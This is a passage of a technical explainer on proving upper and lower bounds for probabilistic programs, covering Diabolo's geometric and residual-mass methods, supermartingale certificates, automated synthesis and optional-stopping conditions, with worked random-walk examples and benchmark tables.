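Diabolo, the tool that implements both methods, finds contraction invariants automatically. It treats the masses in the initial block, the decay rates and c as unknowns. Comparing two eventually geometric distributions takes only finitely many inequalities, one for each entry of the block and one for each decay rate, so the search amounts to solving a system of polynomial inequalities. For the counter, the important one is c · α ≥ 1/2.

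Once the block sizes are fixed, an algorithm can in principle always decide whether such a system has a solution, but even simple programs produce dozens of inequalities and sometimes hundreds. Z3, an SMT solver, handled only the simplest problems. Diabolo instead uses IPOPT, a numerical optimiser, which is much faster but makes rounding errors and sometimes returns values that slightly violate the inequalities. Diabolo therefore makes the inequalities a little stricter before passing them to IPOPT, then checks the invariant it returns using exact fractions, so the optimiser's errors can't make a bound wrong.

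Unrolling would make the system much larger. To limit this problem, Diabolo first solves the system without unrolling, then keeps the decay rates and c fixed. The remaining unknowns appear only linearly, which makes the problem far easier to solve. Several of the benchmarks would have been unsolvable otherwise.

### When geometric bounds exist

A geometric bound implies that large values become exponentially rare, so a program whose large values are more common than that has no such bound. Suppose Y starts at 1 and doubles each time a fair coin shows heads, until the first tails. Y ends at 2ᵐ with probability (1/2)ᵐ⁺¹, so each m adds 1/2 to the expected value. The expected value is therefore infinite, and no sound method can find a finite upper bound on it.

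Zaiser and colleagues prove that a geometric bound exists only if the probability that the program is still running after n steps also decreases exponentially. The walk with equally likely steps and no upper barrier therefore has no geometric bound, even if we only want to know where it ends, because its expected running time is infinite. The residual mass method still gives correct bounds for this walk, though they improve slowly.

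They also give three conditions that together guarantee a bound. The loop body may only add or subtract 1, branch on coin flips and contain failing observations. The loop condition must ensure that the variables are large enough for every subtraction in the body. Some weighted sum of the variables, with non-negative weights, must decrease on average in each iteration. A walk that stops only at 0 meets these conditions if it moves up with probability below 1/2, because its position then decreases on average. Diabolo also finds bounds for many loops that don't meet these conditions.

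The analysis also loses precision when variables depend on each other. In one example, a first loop increases X₁ and X₂ together until a coin shows tails, and a second loop decreases them together until they reach 0. Both variables always end at 0. But in an eventually geometric distribution, the variables are independent outside the initial block. To cover the states where both variables equal some large n, the distribution must also put mass on states where one is large and the other is 0. The analysis then can't rule out that the second loop leaves one variable with a large value. With 30 unrollings, Diabolo bounds the final expected value by 0.007, but its tail bound still decreases only like 0.5001ⁿ, even though the true tail is zero.

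### How well Diabolo works

The evaluation used 43 programs with loops, 29 from the collections of three existing tools and 14 written by the researchers. Diabolo found geometric bounds for 37 of them (86%), taking at most three seconds for each when it did no unrolling. No geometric bound exists for five of the other six, and the last exceeded the five-minute limit.

The success rate depends on which programs the researchers included. They excluded 27 that used features their language lacks: continuous distributions (15), comparisons of two variables (seven), negative numbers (four) and multiplication (one). Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 37 out of 70, or 53%, although the paper notes that some could be rewritten in the supported language.

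The bounds on expected values are often tight, as these results show:

| Program | True expected value | Diabolo's bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 1 | [0.9999, 1.006] | 0.12 s |
| Throws in the die game | 1.5 | [1.499, 1.501] | 0.15 s |
| Rounds to collect five coupons | 11.42 | [11.41, 11.56] | 48 s |
| Steps of the walk until it reaches 0 | 2 | [1.999, 2.542] | 1.5 s |
| Random walk in two dimensions | unknown | [7.394, 100.4] | 80 s |
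| Random walk in three dimensions | unknown | [9.443, 685,000] | 290 s |
| brp_obs | 4.989 × 10⁻¹⁰ | [4.989 × 10⁻¹⁰, 1.489 × 10⁻⁹] | 0.61 s |

The walk in this table has no barrier at 20. Its bounds are looser than the counter's because long runs are more common, and the problem becomes severe in two and three dimensions. The last program's upper bound is only about three times the true value, so bounds can be tight even for very small quantities. At this setting, however, the bound is not tight enough to prove that the quantity stays below 10⁻⁹, although it does.

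Zaiser and colleagues describe Diabolo as fully automatic, unlike the method of Klinkenberg and colleagues, in which the user must supply the form of the invariant. Diabolo does find the invariant by itself, but Zaiser's team changed its default settings for 23 programs to get good bounds on expected values. They adjusted the number of unrollings or the size of the initial block, or turned off a slow optimisation step.

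They also compared Diabolo with Polar, a tool that computes exact expected values for a restricted class of loops. Of the 18 programs that Polar can handle in theory, it finished 11 within five minutes, and Diabolo found bounds for 16. Polar's answers are exact when it succeeds, so the two tools complement each other.

For probabilities alone, the residual mass method is faster still. The researchers ran it and GuBPI on three programs with settings that produced the same bounds:

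| Program | GuBPI | Residual mass |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0.7 s | 0.006 s |
| Walk that stops only at 0 | 90 s | 0.002 s |
| Die game | 156 s | 0.0008 s |

On the die game, the residual mass method is about 200,000 times faster than GuBPI. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because GuBPI also has to handle continuous draws and continuous evidence, which brings no benefit here. The result still supports using a specialised method when a program is discrete.

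The residual mass method also gives tighter bounds on the probabilities of small values than geometric bounds do. Its upper bound stays flat beyond the last unrolled iteration, whereas a geometric bound keeps falling. The residual mass method is therefore the natural first choice for a safety question about one harmful event in a loop that usually ends quickly. Geometric bounds are needed for expected values, large outcomes and loops that would take too many unrollings.

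Neither method, as implemented in Diabolo, applies to the triangle event, because all variables must be non-negative whole numbers. The starting values must also be fixed, so a proof for a walk that begins at position 1 doesn't cover one that begins at position 2. The residual mass method looks easier to extend, since it needs only an exact way to analyse the loop-free part of a program. Negative numbers would pose little difficulty, and an existing exact method could add partial support for continuous distributions. For geometric bounds, Zaiser and colleagues suggest replacing the geometric tails with exponential ones, but say it is unclear whether this would work.

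## Upper bounds from supermartingales

The methods of the last section follow probability forwards from a fixed starting state, so each new start needs a new calculation. We can also work backwards by looking for a function whose value at each state is at least the probability of harm from that state. Checking this function against a single iteration of the loop proves the bound for all starting states without unrolling the loop.

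### The rule and its proof

Let f assign a number to every state of a loop, and suppose that

1. f(σ) ≥ 0 in every state σ,
2. f(σ) ≥ 1 in every harmful state,
3. in every state where the loop continues, the expected value of f after one more iteration is at most f(σ).

Then a run that starts in σ reaches a harmful state with probability at most f(σ). The conditions need to hold only in states that the program can reach, or in any set that contains them.

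By condition 3, the values of f along a run form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. For example, suppose a gambler who can't go into debt plays games whose odds are fair or against him. If he starts with 5 pounds, the probability that he ever holds 100 pounds is at most 5%, because a larger probability would give him more than 5 pounds on average.

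The proof of the rule makes this precise. Freeze each run as soon as it reaches a harmful state or leaves the loop, so that f keeps its value from then on. By condition 3, the expected value of f after n iterations is at most f(σ). Write pₙ for the probability that the run has reached a harmful state by then. On these runs f is at least 1, and on all others it is at least 0, so

f(σ) ≥ expected value of f after n iterations ≥ 1 · pₙ + 0 · (1 − pₙ) = pₙ.

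This is true for every n, and pₙ rises to the probability of ever reaching harm as n grows, so that probability is also at most f(σ). The same argument proves that a non-negative supermartingale with initial value a reaches the level c with probability at most a/c, which is the maximal inequality for supermartingales.

The first condition is easy to overlook, but without it the bound can be false. For the walk, the function x − 19 equals 1 at the harmful position 20 and falls by 1/2 on average in each step. Without condition 1, this function would give an impossible upper bound of −18 on the probability of harm from position 1.

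The rule also follows from the loop equation. Suppose the event is harm and every run stops as soon as it reaches harm, and let Φ(W) be the right-hand side of the equation. For a non-negative f, the conditions amount to Φ(f) ≤ f. The true probability is the limit of the sequence 0, Φ(0), Φ(Φ(0)) and so on. Since 0 ≤ f, and a larger W never gives a smaller Φ(W), we get Φ(0) ≤ Φ(f) ≤ f, then Φ(Φ(0)) ≤ Φ(f) ≤ f, and so on. Every member of the sequence is at most f, so its limit is too. Checking that Φ(f) ≤ f therefore proves the bound without computing the sequence.

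This principle is known as Park induction. The rule has no other conditions, so the program doesn't have to terminate almost surely. *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points* (Kura, Unno and Tsukada, 2026) gives the example of a walk that moves down with probability 1/3, moves up otherwise, and stops only at 0. The function (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the position, satisfies the conditions with "reaches 0" as the event. The walk therefore stops from position 1 with probability at most 1/2, which is the exact value. Unrolling can't establish this bound, because its upper bound stays at 1 for such a walk. Reversing the inequalities gives a valid rule for lower bounds only under further conditions.

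### A certificate for the walk

The simplest candidate for the walk is f(x) = x/20. It is 0 at position 0 and 1 at position 20, and in between its expected next value is

¼ · (x + 1)/20 + ¾ · (x − 1)/20 = (x − ½)/20,

which is less than x/20. The probability of harm from position 1 is therefore at most 0.05. This is a correct bound with a two-line proof, but it is almost 90 million times the true value.

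Now take f(x) = 3^(x−20). It is positive everywhere and equals 1 at position 20. A step up multiplies it by 3 and a step down divides it by 3, so its expected next value is

¼ · 3 · f(x) + ¾ · ⅓ · f(x) = f(x).

From position 1, the bound is 3⁻¹⁹, or about 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is about 1.5 times the true probability of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and low enough to prove that the walk meets a harm threshold of 10⁻⁹. The residual mass method needed 111 steps for the same proof.

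The small excess comes from position 0, where the function is 3⁻²⁰ but the probability of harm is 0. Subtracting 3⁻²⁰ and rescaling gives (3ˣ − 1)/(3²⁰ − 1), which is the exact solution.

The certificate also covers other starting positions. From position 10, the probability of harm is at most 3⁻¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The same calculation works for any upper barrier N if we use 3^(x−N). The bound from position 1 is then 3^(1−N), which is below the 10⁻⁹ threshold when N is at least 20. With N = 19, the true probability is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, so 20 is the lowest barrier that meets the threshold.

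Exponential functions suit this problem because harm requires a long series of unlikely steps, so each position further from the barrier reduces the probability of harm by a factor of about 3. An exponential function also falls by a constant factor per position. A linear function falls by a constant amount, so it can't get from 1 at position 20 to nearly zero at position 1 without becoming negative at 0. A quadratic function does only a little better, since the best one that satisfies the conditions, x²/400, gives a bound of 0.0025. Moving the barrier from 20 to 40 only halves the linear bound but reduces the exponential bound to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

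### Repulsing supermartingales

Supermartingales first became popular in program analysis as a way to prove termination. A ranking supermartingale is a non-negative function of the state whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount in each step, which can't continue for ever. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016), in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, studied programs that stop with high probability but not with certainty, such as this one:

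```
x := 10
while x ≥ 0:
    if x ≤ 100 then x := x + uniform(−2, 1)
    else x := x + uniform(−1, 2)
```

While x is at most 100, it falls by 1/2 per step on average, and the loop soon stops. Above 100, x tends to rise, and the loop may never stop. An ordinary invariant must hold on every run, so it can't exclude values above 100. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore introduced stochastic invariants, which are constraints that a run violates with probability at most p. If x ≤ 100 is a stochastic invariant, and a ranking supermartingale shows that the loop stops as long as x never exceeds 100, the program stops with probability at least 1 − p.

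Chatterjee and colleagues bound p with a repulsing supermartingale, a function η that is at least 0 on the bad states and falls on average everywhere else. A run that starts where η is negative tends to move away from the bad states. Unlike f in the rule above, η can be negative, so its starting value isn't itself a probability bound. They get one from Azuma's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sequence with bounded steps deviates far from its expected course.

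Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs*, get a tighter bound by turning η into a function that satisfies the rule. For any t > 0, exp(t · η) is positive everywhere and at least 1 on the bad states, so only condition 3 remains. Suppose that η falls by at least ε on average in each step, and that its change always lies in an interval of width Δ. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, then gives

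expected value of exp(t · change) ≤ exp(−tε + t²Δ²/8).

The right-hand side is at most 1 as long as t ≤ 8ε/Δ². Setting t = 8ε/Δ² gives the lowest bound, exp((8ε/Δ²) · η) at the starting state. Wang and colleagues show that the exponent in the older Azuma bound is at best half as large.

For the walk, take η(x) = x − 20 and count each iteration as one step. Then ε = 1/2 and Δ = 2, so t = 1. The three approaches give the following bounds from position 1:

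| Method | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|
| Azuma's inequality | at best e^(−9.5) ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hoeffding's lemma | e⁻¹⁹ ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Best exponential function | 3⁻¹⁹ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Only the last bound is below 10⁻⁹. Hoeffding's lemma uses only the average and range of the steps, so its t must be valid for every distribution with the same average and range. The exact calculation uses the step probabilities, which allow t = ln 3, or about 1.10.

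The difference is much larger for the program above. Chatterjee and colleagues report that x exceeds 100 with probability less than 10⁻⁵. But exp(1.54 · (x − 100)) also satisfies the rule, since one step with a uniform draw between −2 and 1 multiplies it by 0.9997 on average. Its value at x = 10 is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

### Finding the function automatically

So far we have guessed f. A synthesis algorithm instead chooses a template for f, which is a formula with unknown coefficients, and turns the conditions of the rule into constraints on those coefficients. It then minimizes the bound at the starting state subject to those constraints. This is difficult because the conditions must hold in infinitely many states, but a solver can handle only finitely many constraints.

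For linear templates, Farkas' lemma solves this problem. It states that a linear inequality holds throughout a non-empty polyhedron exactly when we can derive it by adding non-negative multiples of the inequalities that define the polyhedron. For example, 2x + 3y ≤ 12 holds whenever x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2, because it is twice the first inequality plus three times the second. The multipliers become additional unknowns and the program variables disappear, so an ordinary linear programming solver can find the unknowns. This procedure finds x/20 for the walk. For polynomial templates, theorems called Positivstellensätze play the same role, and the resulting problems are harder but still manageable when the polynomials are small.

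Chatterjee and colleagues find linear repulsing supermartingales this way in polynomial time if the user supplies the constraint for the stochastic invariant. Searching for that constraint as well introduces products of unknowns, which require a kind of solver that needs much more computation.

Wang and colleagues also search for exponential functions directly. Their main example is a race in which a tortoise starts 40 units ahead of a hare:

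```
x := 40; y := 0
while x ≤ 99 and y ≤ 99:
    x := x + 1
    if flip(1/2) then y := y + 2
assert x ≥ 100
```

The assertion fails if the hare, at position y, reaches 100 first. The template is f(x, y) = exp(ax + by + c). Condition 1 holds automatically. Condition 2 requires ax + by + c ≥ 0 whenever x ≤ 99 and y ≥ 100, which is equivalent to

a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 and 99a + 100b + c ≥ 0.

For condition 3, we divide both sides by f(x, y). The current positions cancel, leaving

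½ · exp(a + 2b) + ½ · exp(a) ≤ 1.

It remains to minimise f(40, 0) = exp(40a + c). The solution has a ≈ −1.19, b ≈ 0.86 and c ≈ 31.79, and proves that the hare wins with probability at most 1.52 × 10⁻⁷. (The main text of the paper prints 4.26 for b, which would violate condition 3, but its appendix gives 0.85.)

The hare wins if at least 50 of its first 59 coin flips are heads. This has probability 2.63 × 10⁻⁸, so the certified bound is about 5.8 times the true value. The bound equals the Chernoff bound, the textbook exponential estimate for a sum of coin flips, but the algorithm obtained it from the program without treating such sums specially.

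In larger programs, each location in the code has its own coefficients and the variables no longer cancel completely. Wang and colleagues therefore write each polyhedron as the sum of a bounded part, described by its corners, and a set of directions in which it extends forever. The constraint holds throughout the polyhedron exactly when it holds at the corners and none of its exponents increases in those directions. This leaves finitely many constraints, each of which is either linear or requires a sum of exponentials to be at most 1. Such problems are convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

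The algorithm applies to affine programs, in which all conditions and assignments are linear, and requires a linear description of the reachable states. It is complete in the sense that, if an exponential function with a linear exponent satisfies the rule, it finds one as close to the best as the user wishes. The resulting bound may still be far from the true probability. In the race, no function of this form gives a bound below 1.52 × 10⁻⁷.

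### How much the bounds improve

Wang and colleagues compared both of their algorithms with earlier results. Some of their bounds are:

| Event | Earlier bound | Hoeffding's lemma | Convex optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sum is 75 or more above its mean | 1.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.44 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.17 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A robot's position is 1.8 or more above its mean | 2.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.166 | 9.64 × 10⁻⁶ |
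| Collecting five coupons takes over 100 rounds | 0.006 | 0.102 | 7.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A walk takes over 500 steps to reach 100 | 1.40 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.57 × 10⁻¹² |
| A walk from 10 exceeds 1000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 7.82 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ |
| The hare wins the race | none | 9.08 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁷ |

Convex optimisation gave the lowest bound on every benchmark and never took more than 1.72 seconds. The algorithm based on Hoeffding's lemma has the better theoretical guarantee because it always runs in polynomial time, but it took 41 to 127 seconds. Its bound for the robot example is more than 8,000 times higher than the earlier one and useless for most purposes, although Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm's bounds as slightly looser than earlier ones in some cases.

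A short calculation confirms the improvement of 202 orders of magnitude for the walk from 10. The walk moves up by 1 or down by 2 with equal probability, so a function rˣ satisfies condition 3 if r/2 + 1/(2r²) ≤ 1. The largest such r is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The walk violates its assertion at 1001, which is 991 positions above the start, so the bound is 1.618⁻⁹⁹¹, or about 7.8 × 10⁻²⁰⁸. The earlier bound was 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ mainly because the method that produced it was weak.

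The paper's largest improvement is 3,213 orders of magnitude, for a walk in three dimensions. The bound in the results table is 10⁻³²³⁰, but the function printed in the appendix gives only about 10⁻²⁸⁰³. Both numbers are far below any safety threshold, so such improvements have less practical value than their size might imply. The better bounds matter more in the coupon and race examples, where they could change the outcome of a real safety check.

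Wang and colleagues worked out the linear descriptions of the reachable states by hand, though other tools can often generate them. The paper also gives an algorithm for lower bounds, which requires the program to terminate almost surely.

### Checking a function when the draws are continuous

Condition 3 contains an expected value, which for a continuous draw is an integral. This integral has a simple formula for exponentials of uniform draws but may have none for other functions, and even simple programs can produce numbers that solvers handle badly. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (Batz, Katoen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the integral with a Riemann sum. To get an upper bound, it divides the range of a uniform draw into N equal intervals, takes the largest value of the function on each, and averages these values. This average is at least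 as large as the true expected value, so if f satisfies condition 3 with the average, it also satisfies the condition with the expected value.

Their example estimates π by drawing M random points in the unit square and counting those within distance 1 of the corner (0, 0):

```
i := 1; count := 0
while i ≤ M:
    x := uniform(0, 1); y := uniform(0, 1)
    if x² + y² ≤ 1 then count := count + 1
    i := i + 1
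```

The quantity of interest is now the expected final value of `count`, not a probability. The rule still works if f is at least as large as `count` when the loop stops. Batz and colleagues use the function

f = count + 0.85 · (number of rounds left).

Each round lowers the second term by 0.85 and raises the expected value of `count` by the probability that a point lands in the quarter circle, which is π/4, or about 0.785. With N = 16, the upper Riemann sum includes 214 of the 256 cells, giving 0.836. This is below 0.85, so the check succeeds and the expected count is at most 0.85 · M for every M.

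Simpler ways of removing the integral would not be sound. Replacing each draw with its average, 1/2, would put every point inside the quarter circle. Replacing the uniform distribution with N equally likely values could give an answer above or below the true one.

An SMT solver can check the inequality for an arbitrary point in each interval instead of finding the largest value there, because a maximum is at most b exactly when every value is at most b. Batz and colleagues built this into Caesar, an existing verifier for discrete programs. For the triangle event, Riemann sums with N = 10 give the same bounds as Monniaux's method, 0.10 and 0.21.

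Riemann sums always overestimate a little, so f needs some slack in condition 3. In the program by Chatterjee and colleagues, exp(1.54 · (x − 100)) has almost none, so the check fails if we divide the draw into 20 or even 100 intervals. If we reduce 1.54 to 1.3, a step multiplies the function by 0.92 on average, and 25 intervals are enough. The bound rises from 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹, but it is still tiny, and a solver can check the proof with simple arithmetic.

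Batz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the sums converge to the true expected values for programs without loops. For loops, the upper sums can stay above the true value however large N is. They also prove that, for a fairly general class of programs, an algorithm can eventually refute any false upper bound, but no algorithm can confirm every true one. The user has to supply f, and the paper treats only loops that don't contain other loops. The uniform distribution is the only continuous one supported directly. The rule also covers programs with yes-or-no observations, where it bounds the unnormalised probability.

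### True bounds that fail the check

Sometimes a claimed bound is true but condition 3 fails. Basgöze, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*, give the example of a loop that flips a fair coin, stops on heads, and adds 1 to a cost on tails. The expected cost is 1. Suppose we claim that it is at most 1 in every state, including the state in which the loop has already stopped. One iteration from the start then gives

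½ · 1 + ½ · (1 + 1) = 1.5,

which is more than 1, so the check fails. The claim was needlessly high in the stopped state, where the remaining cost is 0. A technique called k-induction corrects this by applying the loop equation to the claim, keeping the smaller of the old and new values in each state, and repeating the check. After one correction, the calculation becomes ½ · 0 + ½ · (1 + 1) = 1, and the check succeeds. Further rounds can prove more claims, but some true bounds fail after any number of rounds.

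Each round goes through the loop body again, and the number of cases can double with every branch. For example, a program might loop over an array of N numbers and flip a coin for each positive entry, setting x to 0 on heads. Existing tools express the expected value of x as 2ᴺ cases, one for each combination of positive and non-positive entries, even though the result depends only on how many entries are positive. Typed extended decision diagrams merge cases with the same continuation, so the diagram for this program grows only with the square of N. An SMT solver also removes combinations of conditions that can't occur, which in another example reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

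With these diagrams, Basgöze and colleagues verified a network protocol with 25 participants, up from a previous limit of 5. Their tool checks bounds but doesn't search for them. It handles discrete programs, including those with unbounded integers and arrays, and can disprove false upper bounds by unrolling the loop.

### Requirements on infinite runs

Omega-regular properties are a broad class of requirements on infinite runs, such as that a server eventually answers every request. They can express more than whether a run ever reaches a bad state. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced supermartingale certificates for proving that such a property holds with probability 1, and left bounds on other probabilities to future work.

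Two papers provided such bounds in 2025, and each describes its certificate as the first of its kind. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) translates the property into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks how far a run has met the property. Its certificate assigns a number to each pair of program state and automaton state. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) extends certificates for probability 1 to certificates for upper and lower bounds. Its algorithm can approximate the true probability as closely as desired, provided that a suitable certificate for the probability-1 part exists. Both methods use templates for polynomial systems and can search for a controller, such as a steering rule, at the same time as the certificate.

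### Where synthesis fails

The most common problem is a template with the wrong shape. If the walk between 0 and 20 moves up and down with equal probability, the chance of harm from position 1 is exactly 1/20, and the linear function x/20 proves it. An exponential function rˣ has to satisfy (r + 1/r)/2 ≤ 1, which is true only for r = 1, so the best exponential bound is 1. The complete algorithm of Wang and colleagues would return this useless bound, because its completeness only concerns the chosen template.

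Exponential templates also fail when the probability of a large draw falls only as a power of its size. The expected value of exp(t · draw) is then infinite for every t > 0, so no exponential function that increases with the draw can satisfy condition 3. Polynomial templates sometimes work here, but they give poor bounds on events that require many unlikely steps. Some tools support only one kind of template. For example, Kura and colleagues report that their tool for lower bounds can't handle exponential functions, although exact bounds often need them.

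Farkas' lemma and the convex method require linear conditions and assignments, and Positivstellensätze extend the approach only to polynomials. If a program uses a non-polynomial function such as sine, the user has to replace it with polynomial bounds or check a candidate function by other means.

The constraint problem also grows with the number of variables. If 20 variables each lie between two limits, the set of possible states has 2²⁰ corners, or about a million, and the exponential method may need a separate constraint at each one. A polynomial of degree 4 in 20 variables has 10,626 coefficients, and a template needs a separate set for each program location. Wang and colleagues report that the number of constraints rarely grows very large in practice, but their benchmarks have only a handful of variables.

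A loose description of the reachable states can also rule out a good function. For the walk, x/20 is non-negative only if x is. If the description omits the fact that the position never falls below 0, a tool would reject x/20 but still accept 3^(x−20). So when synthesis fails, the user can't tell from that alone whether the program is unsafe, the template has the wrong shape, or the description of the states is too loose.

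## Lower bounds and their extra conditions

A lower bound can sometimes show why a search for an upper bound failed. If we can prove that the probability of harm is above the threshold, the program is unsafe, and a better template would not have helped. We can also use a lower bound to limit how far an upper bound can be from the exact value. For the walk, we know the exact value, and the upper bound 3⁻¹⁹ is only 1.5 times as large. For most programs, we have to compare the upper bound with a lower bound instead. An upper bound on a posterior also requires a lower bound on the normalising constant, because we divide by that constant.

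*Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) mentions other uses of lower bounds. To prove that a randomised algorithm usually gives the right answer, we need a lower bound on the probability that it stops with that answer. If a lower bound on expected running time depends on a secret value, an attacker might learn the secret by timing the program.

### The mirrored check

The upper-bound rule requires that Φ(f) ≤ f, where Φ(f) is the right-hand side of the loop equation. The obvious rule for lower bounds reverses the inequality: if f ≤ Φ(f), conclude that f is a lower bound. This rule is wrong, as a loop that does nothing shows:

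```
while true: do nothing
```

The loop stops with probability 0. An iteration changes nothing, so the loop's equation is W = W, which every function satisfies. The constant 1 therefore passes the mirrored check, and the rule would wrongly imply that the loop stops with probability 1.

The rule also fails for less artificial loops. The upward-drifting walk of Kura and colleagues moves down with probability 1/3 at each step and, starting from position 1, eventually stops with probability 1/2. The constant 1 still passes the mirrored check, because the average of 1 and 1 is 1.

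If f takes values between 0 and 1, we can work out what the mirrored check does prove. Suppose f passes it for some event. Then 1 − f passes the ordinary upper-bound check for the opposite outcome, in which the loop stops without the event. So the probability of that outcome is at most 1 − f, and therefore

f ≤ P(event) + P(the loop never stops).

For the loop that does nothing, this gives 1 ≤ 0 + 1, and for the upward-drifting walk it gives 1 ≤ 1/2 + 1/2. Both inequalities are true, but neither gives a lower bound on the probability of the event alone. If the loop stops with probability 1, the last term is zero and the mirrored rule is correct. Wang and colleagues prove this for any function that is bounded above. They also show that the loop equation has only one bounded solution when the loop stops with probability 1.

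### What the unfinished runs contribute

Expected values can be unbounded, and for these, almost sure termination isn't enough. To see what can go wrong, apply Φ to a candidate f repeatedly. After n rounds the result has two parts:

Φⁿ(f) = lowₙ + restₙ

Here lowₙ is the contribution of the runs that leave the loop by its n-th test, which is the lower bound we get from unrolling. The other part, restₙ, is the expected value of f on the runs that are still going, with finished runs counting as 0.

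If Φ(f) ≤ f, then f ≥ lowₙ + restₙ for every n. Since restₙ is never negative, we can drop it to get f ≥ lowₙ, so f is an upper bound. If f ≤ Φ(f), we get f ≤ lowₙ + restₙ instead. Here restₙ makes the right-hand side larger, so we can drop it only if it shrinks to zero as n grows.

Hark and colleagues show that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. A function that passes the mirrored check is a lower bound if and only if applying Φ to it repeatedly converges to the least solution of the loop equation. For finite values, this means that restₙ goes to zero. They call such a function uniformly integrable, after a closely related condition in probability theory.

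Their counterexample has a loop that stops with probability 1:

```
while running:
    if flip(1/2) then running := false
    else b := b + 1
    k := k + 1
```

If b starts at 0, its expected final value is 1. The variable k counts iterations and has no effect on b. For states in which the loop is still running, try the candidate f = b + 1 + 2ᵏ, and let f = b once it has stopped. One iteration gives

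½ · b + ½ · (b + 1 + 1 + 2ᵏ⁺¹) = b + 1 + 2ᵏ,

so f passes the check with equality. Starting from b = 0 and k = 0, it would give a lower bound of 2 on an expected value of 1. The probability that the loop is still running halves with each iteration, but 2ᵏ doubles, so their product stays at 1 for ever. Almost all runs finish quickly, yet restₙ never falls below 1.

### Optional stopping

Checking directly that restₙ goes to zero means reasoning about infinitely many iterations, which an inductive rule is supposed to avoid. Earlier rules for lower bounds either covered only bounded quantities or asked the user to find the limit of a sequence. Hark and colleagues looked for conditions that involve only finitely many applications of the loop body, and found them in the optional stopping theorem.

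This theorem concerns a gambler who plays games that are fair or in his favour and stops according to some rule. We might expect him to leave with at least as much money, on average, as he brought. The textbook version of the theorem guarantees this in three cases:

1. The number of games has a fixed upper limit.
2. The expected number of games is finite, and the expected size of the change in his money in each game, whatever has happened so far, is at most some constant c.
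3. He stops with probability 1, and his money always stays within fixed limits.

Each iteration of a loop can be seen as a game, with the value of f as the gambler's money. If the mirrored check holds, the games are fair or favourable to the gambler.

In each case, restₙ goes to zero. If the loop takes at most N iterations, no runs are left after N, so restₙ is then zero. If f never exceeds M, restₙ is at most M times the probability of still running, which goes to zero when the loop stops with probability 1. In the remaining case, f on an unfinished run is at most its starting value plus the sizes of all its changes. The expected total of these changes is at most c times the expected number of iterations, which is finite. As unfinished runs become rarer, their contribution to this finite total goes to zero.

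All of these conditions are needed. The loop that does nothing satisfies everything in case 3 except termination. Hark and colleagues' counterexample takes two iterations on average, but f rises or falls by 1 + 2ᵏ in each one. This change has no upper limit, so case 2 doesn't apply.

The expected number of iterations matters as well. Suppose a walk starts at position 1, moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, and stops only at 0. It stops with probability 1, so its expected final position is 0. But f(x) = x passes the mirrored check, since ½(x + 1) + ½(x − 1) = x, and would give a lower bound of 1. Although f changes by exactly 1 in each step, the proof fails, only because the expected number of steps is infinite. After 640,000 steps, about one run in a thousand is still going, but the average position of those runs is about 1,000, so restₙ is still 1.

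The conditions on running time apply only to the number of iterations of the loop under study. An inner loop must stop with probability 1, but the expected running time of the whole program may be infinite. Hark and colleagues also extend the rule to lower bounds on running time. They prove that collecting N different coupons, with one drawn at random each round, has an expected running time of at least N · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). For five coupons this bound is about 11.42, which equals the exact expected number of rounds. They check candidates by hand, but according to Kura and colleagues, a later tool, CEGISPRO2, automates the method for a restricted class of programs.

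### A lower bound for the walk

The walk between 0 and 20 stops with probability 1, so any bounded function that passes the mirrored check gives a lower bound on harm. The exact solution is

h(x) = (3ˣ − 1)/(3²⁰ − 1).

It never exceeds 1 and satisfies the loop equation exactly, so it passes both checks. The probability of harm from position 1 is therefore at least 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the walk fails a harm threshold of 10⁻¹⁰.

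The earlier certificate 3^(x−20) doesn't work as a lower bound. It fails the mirrored check at position 0, where it is positive although harm is impossible.

A rougher function can still meet the conditions. Let f be 4^(x−20) at positions 1 to 20 and 0 at position 0. From position 1, the expected next value is a quarter of f(2), which equals f(1). From positions 2 to 19, one step multiplies f by ¼ · 4 + ¾ · ¼, or about 1.19, on average. The resulting lower bound is 4⁻¹⁹, or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹², which is the probability of nineteen upward steps in a row. This bound is correct but too low to prove that the walk fails the threshold.

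### Finding lower bounds automatically

Wang and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first automated one for finding lower bounds on the probability of violating an assertion. Like their upper-bound algorithm, it uses an exponential template whose exponent is a linear formula in the program variables, but it adds a constraint that keeps the function bounded.

Lower bounds are harder to search for than upper bounds. An upper bound requires a sum of exponentials to be at most 1, and the coefficients that satisfy this form a convex set. A lower bound requires the sum to be at least 1, which makes the set non-convex. Wang and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, that the average exponent is large enough. This suffices by Jensen's inequality, since the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average exponent. The stronger condition is linear, so Farkas'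 lemma and linear programming can solve the problem in polynomial time, but the algorithm misses functions that satisfy only the original condition.

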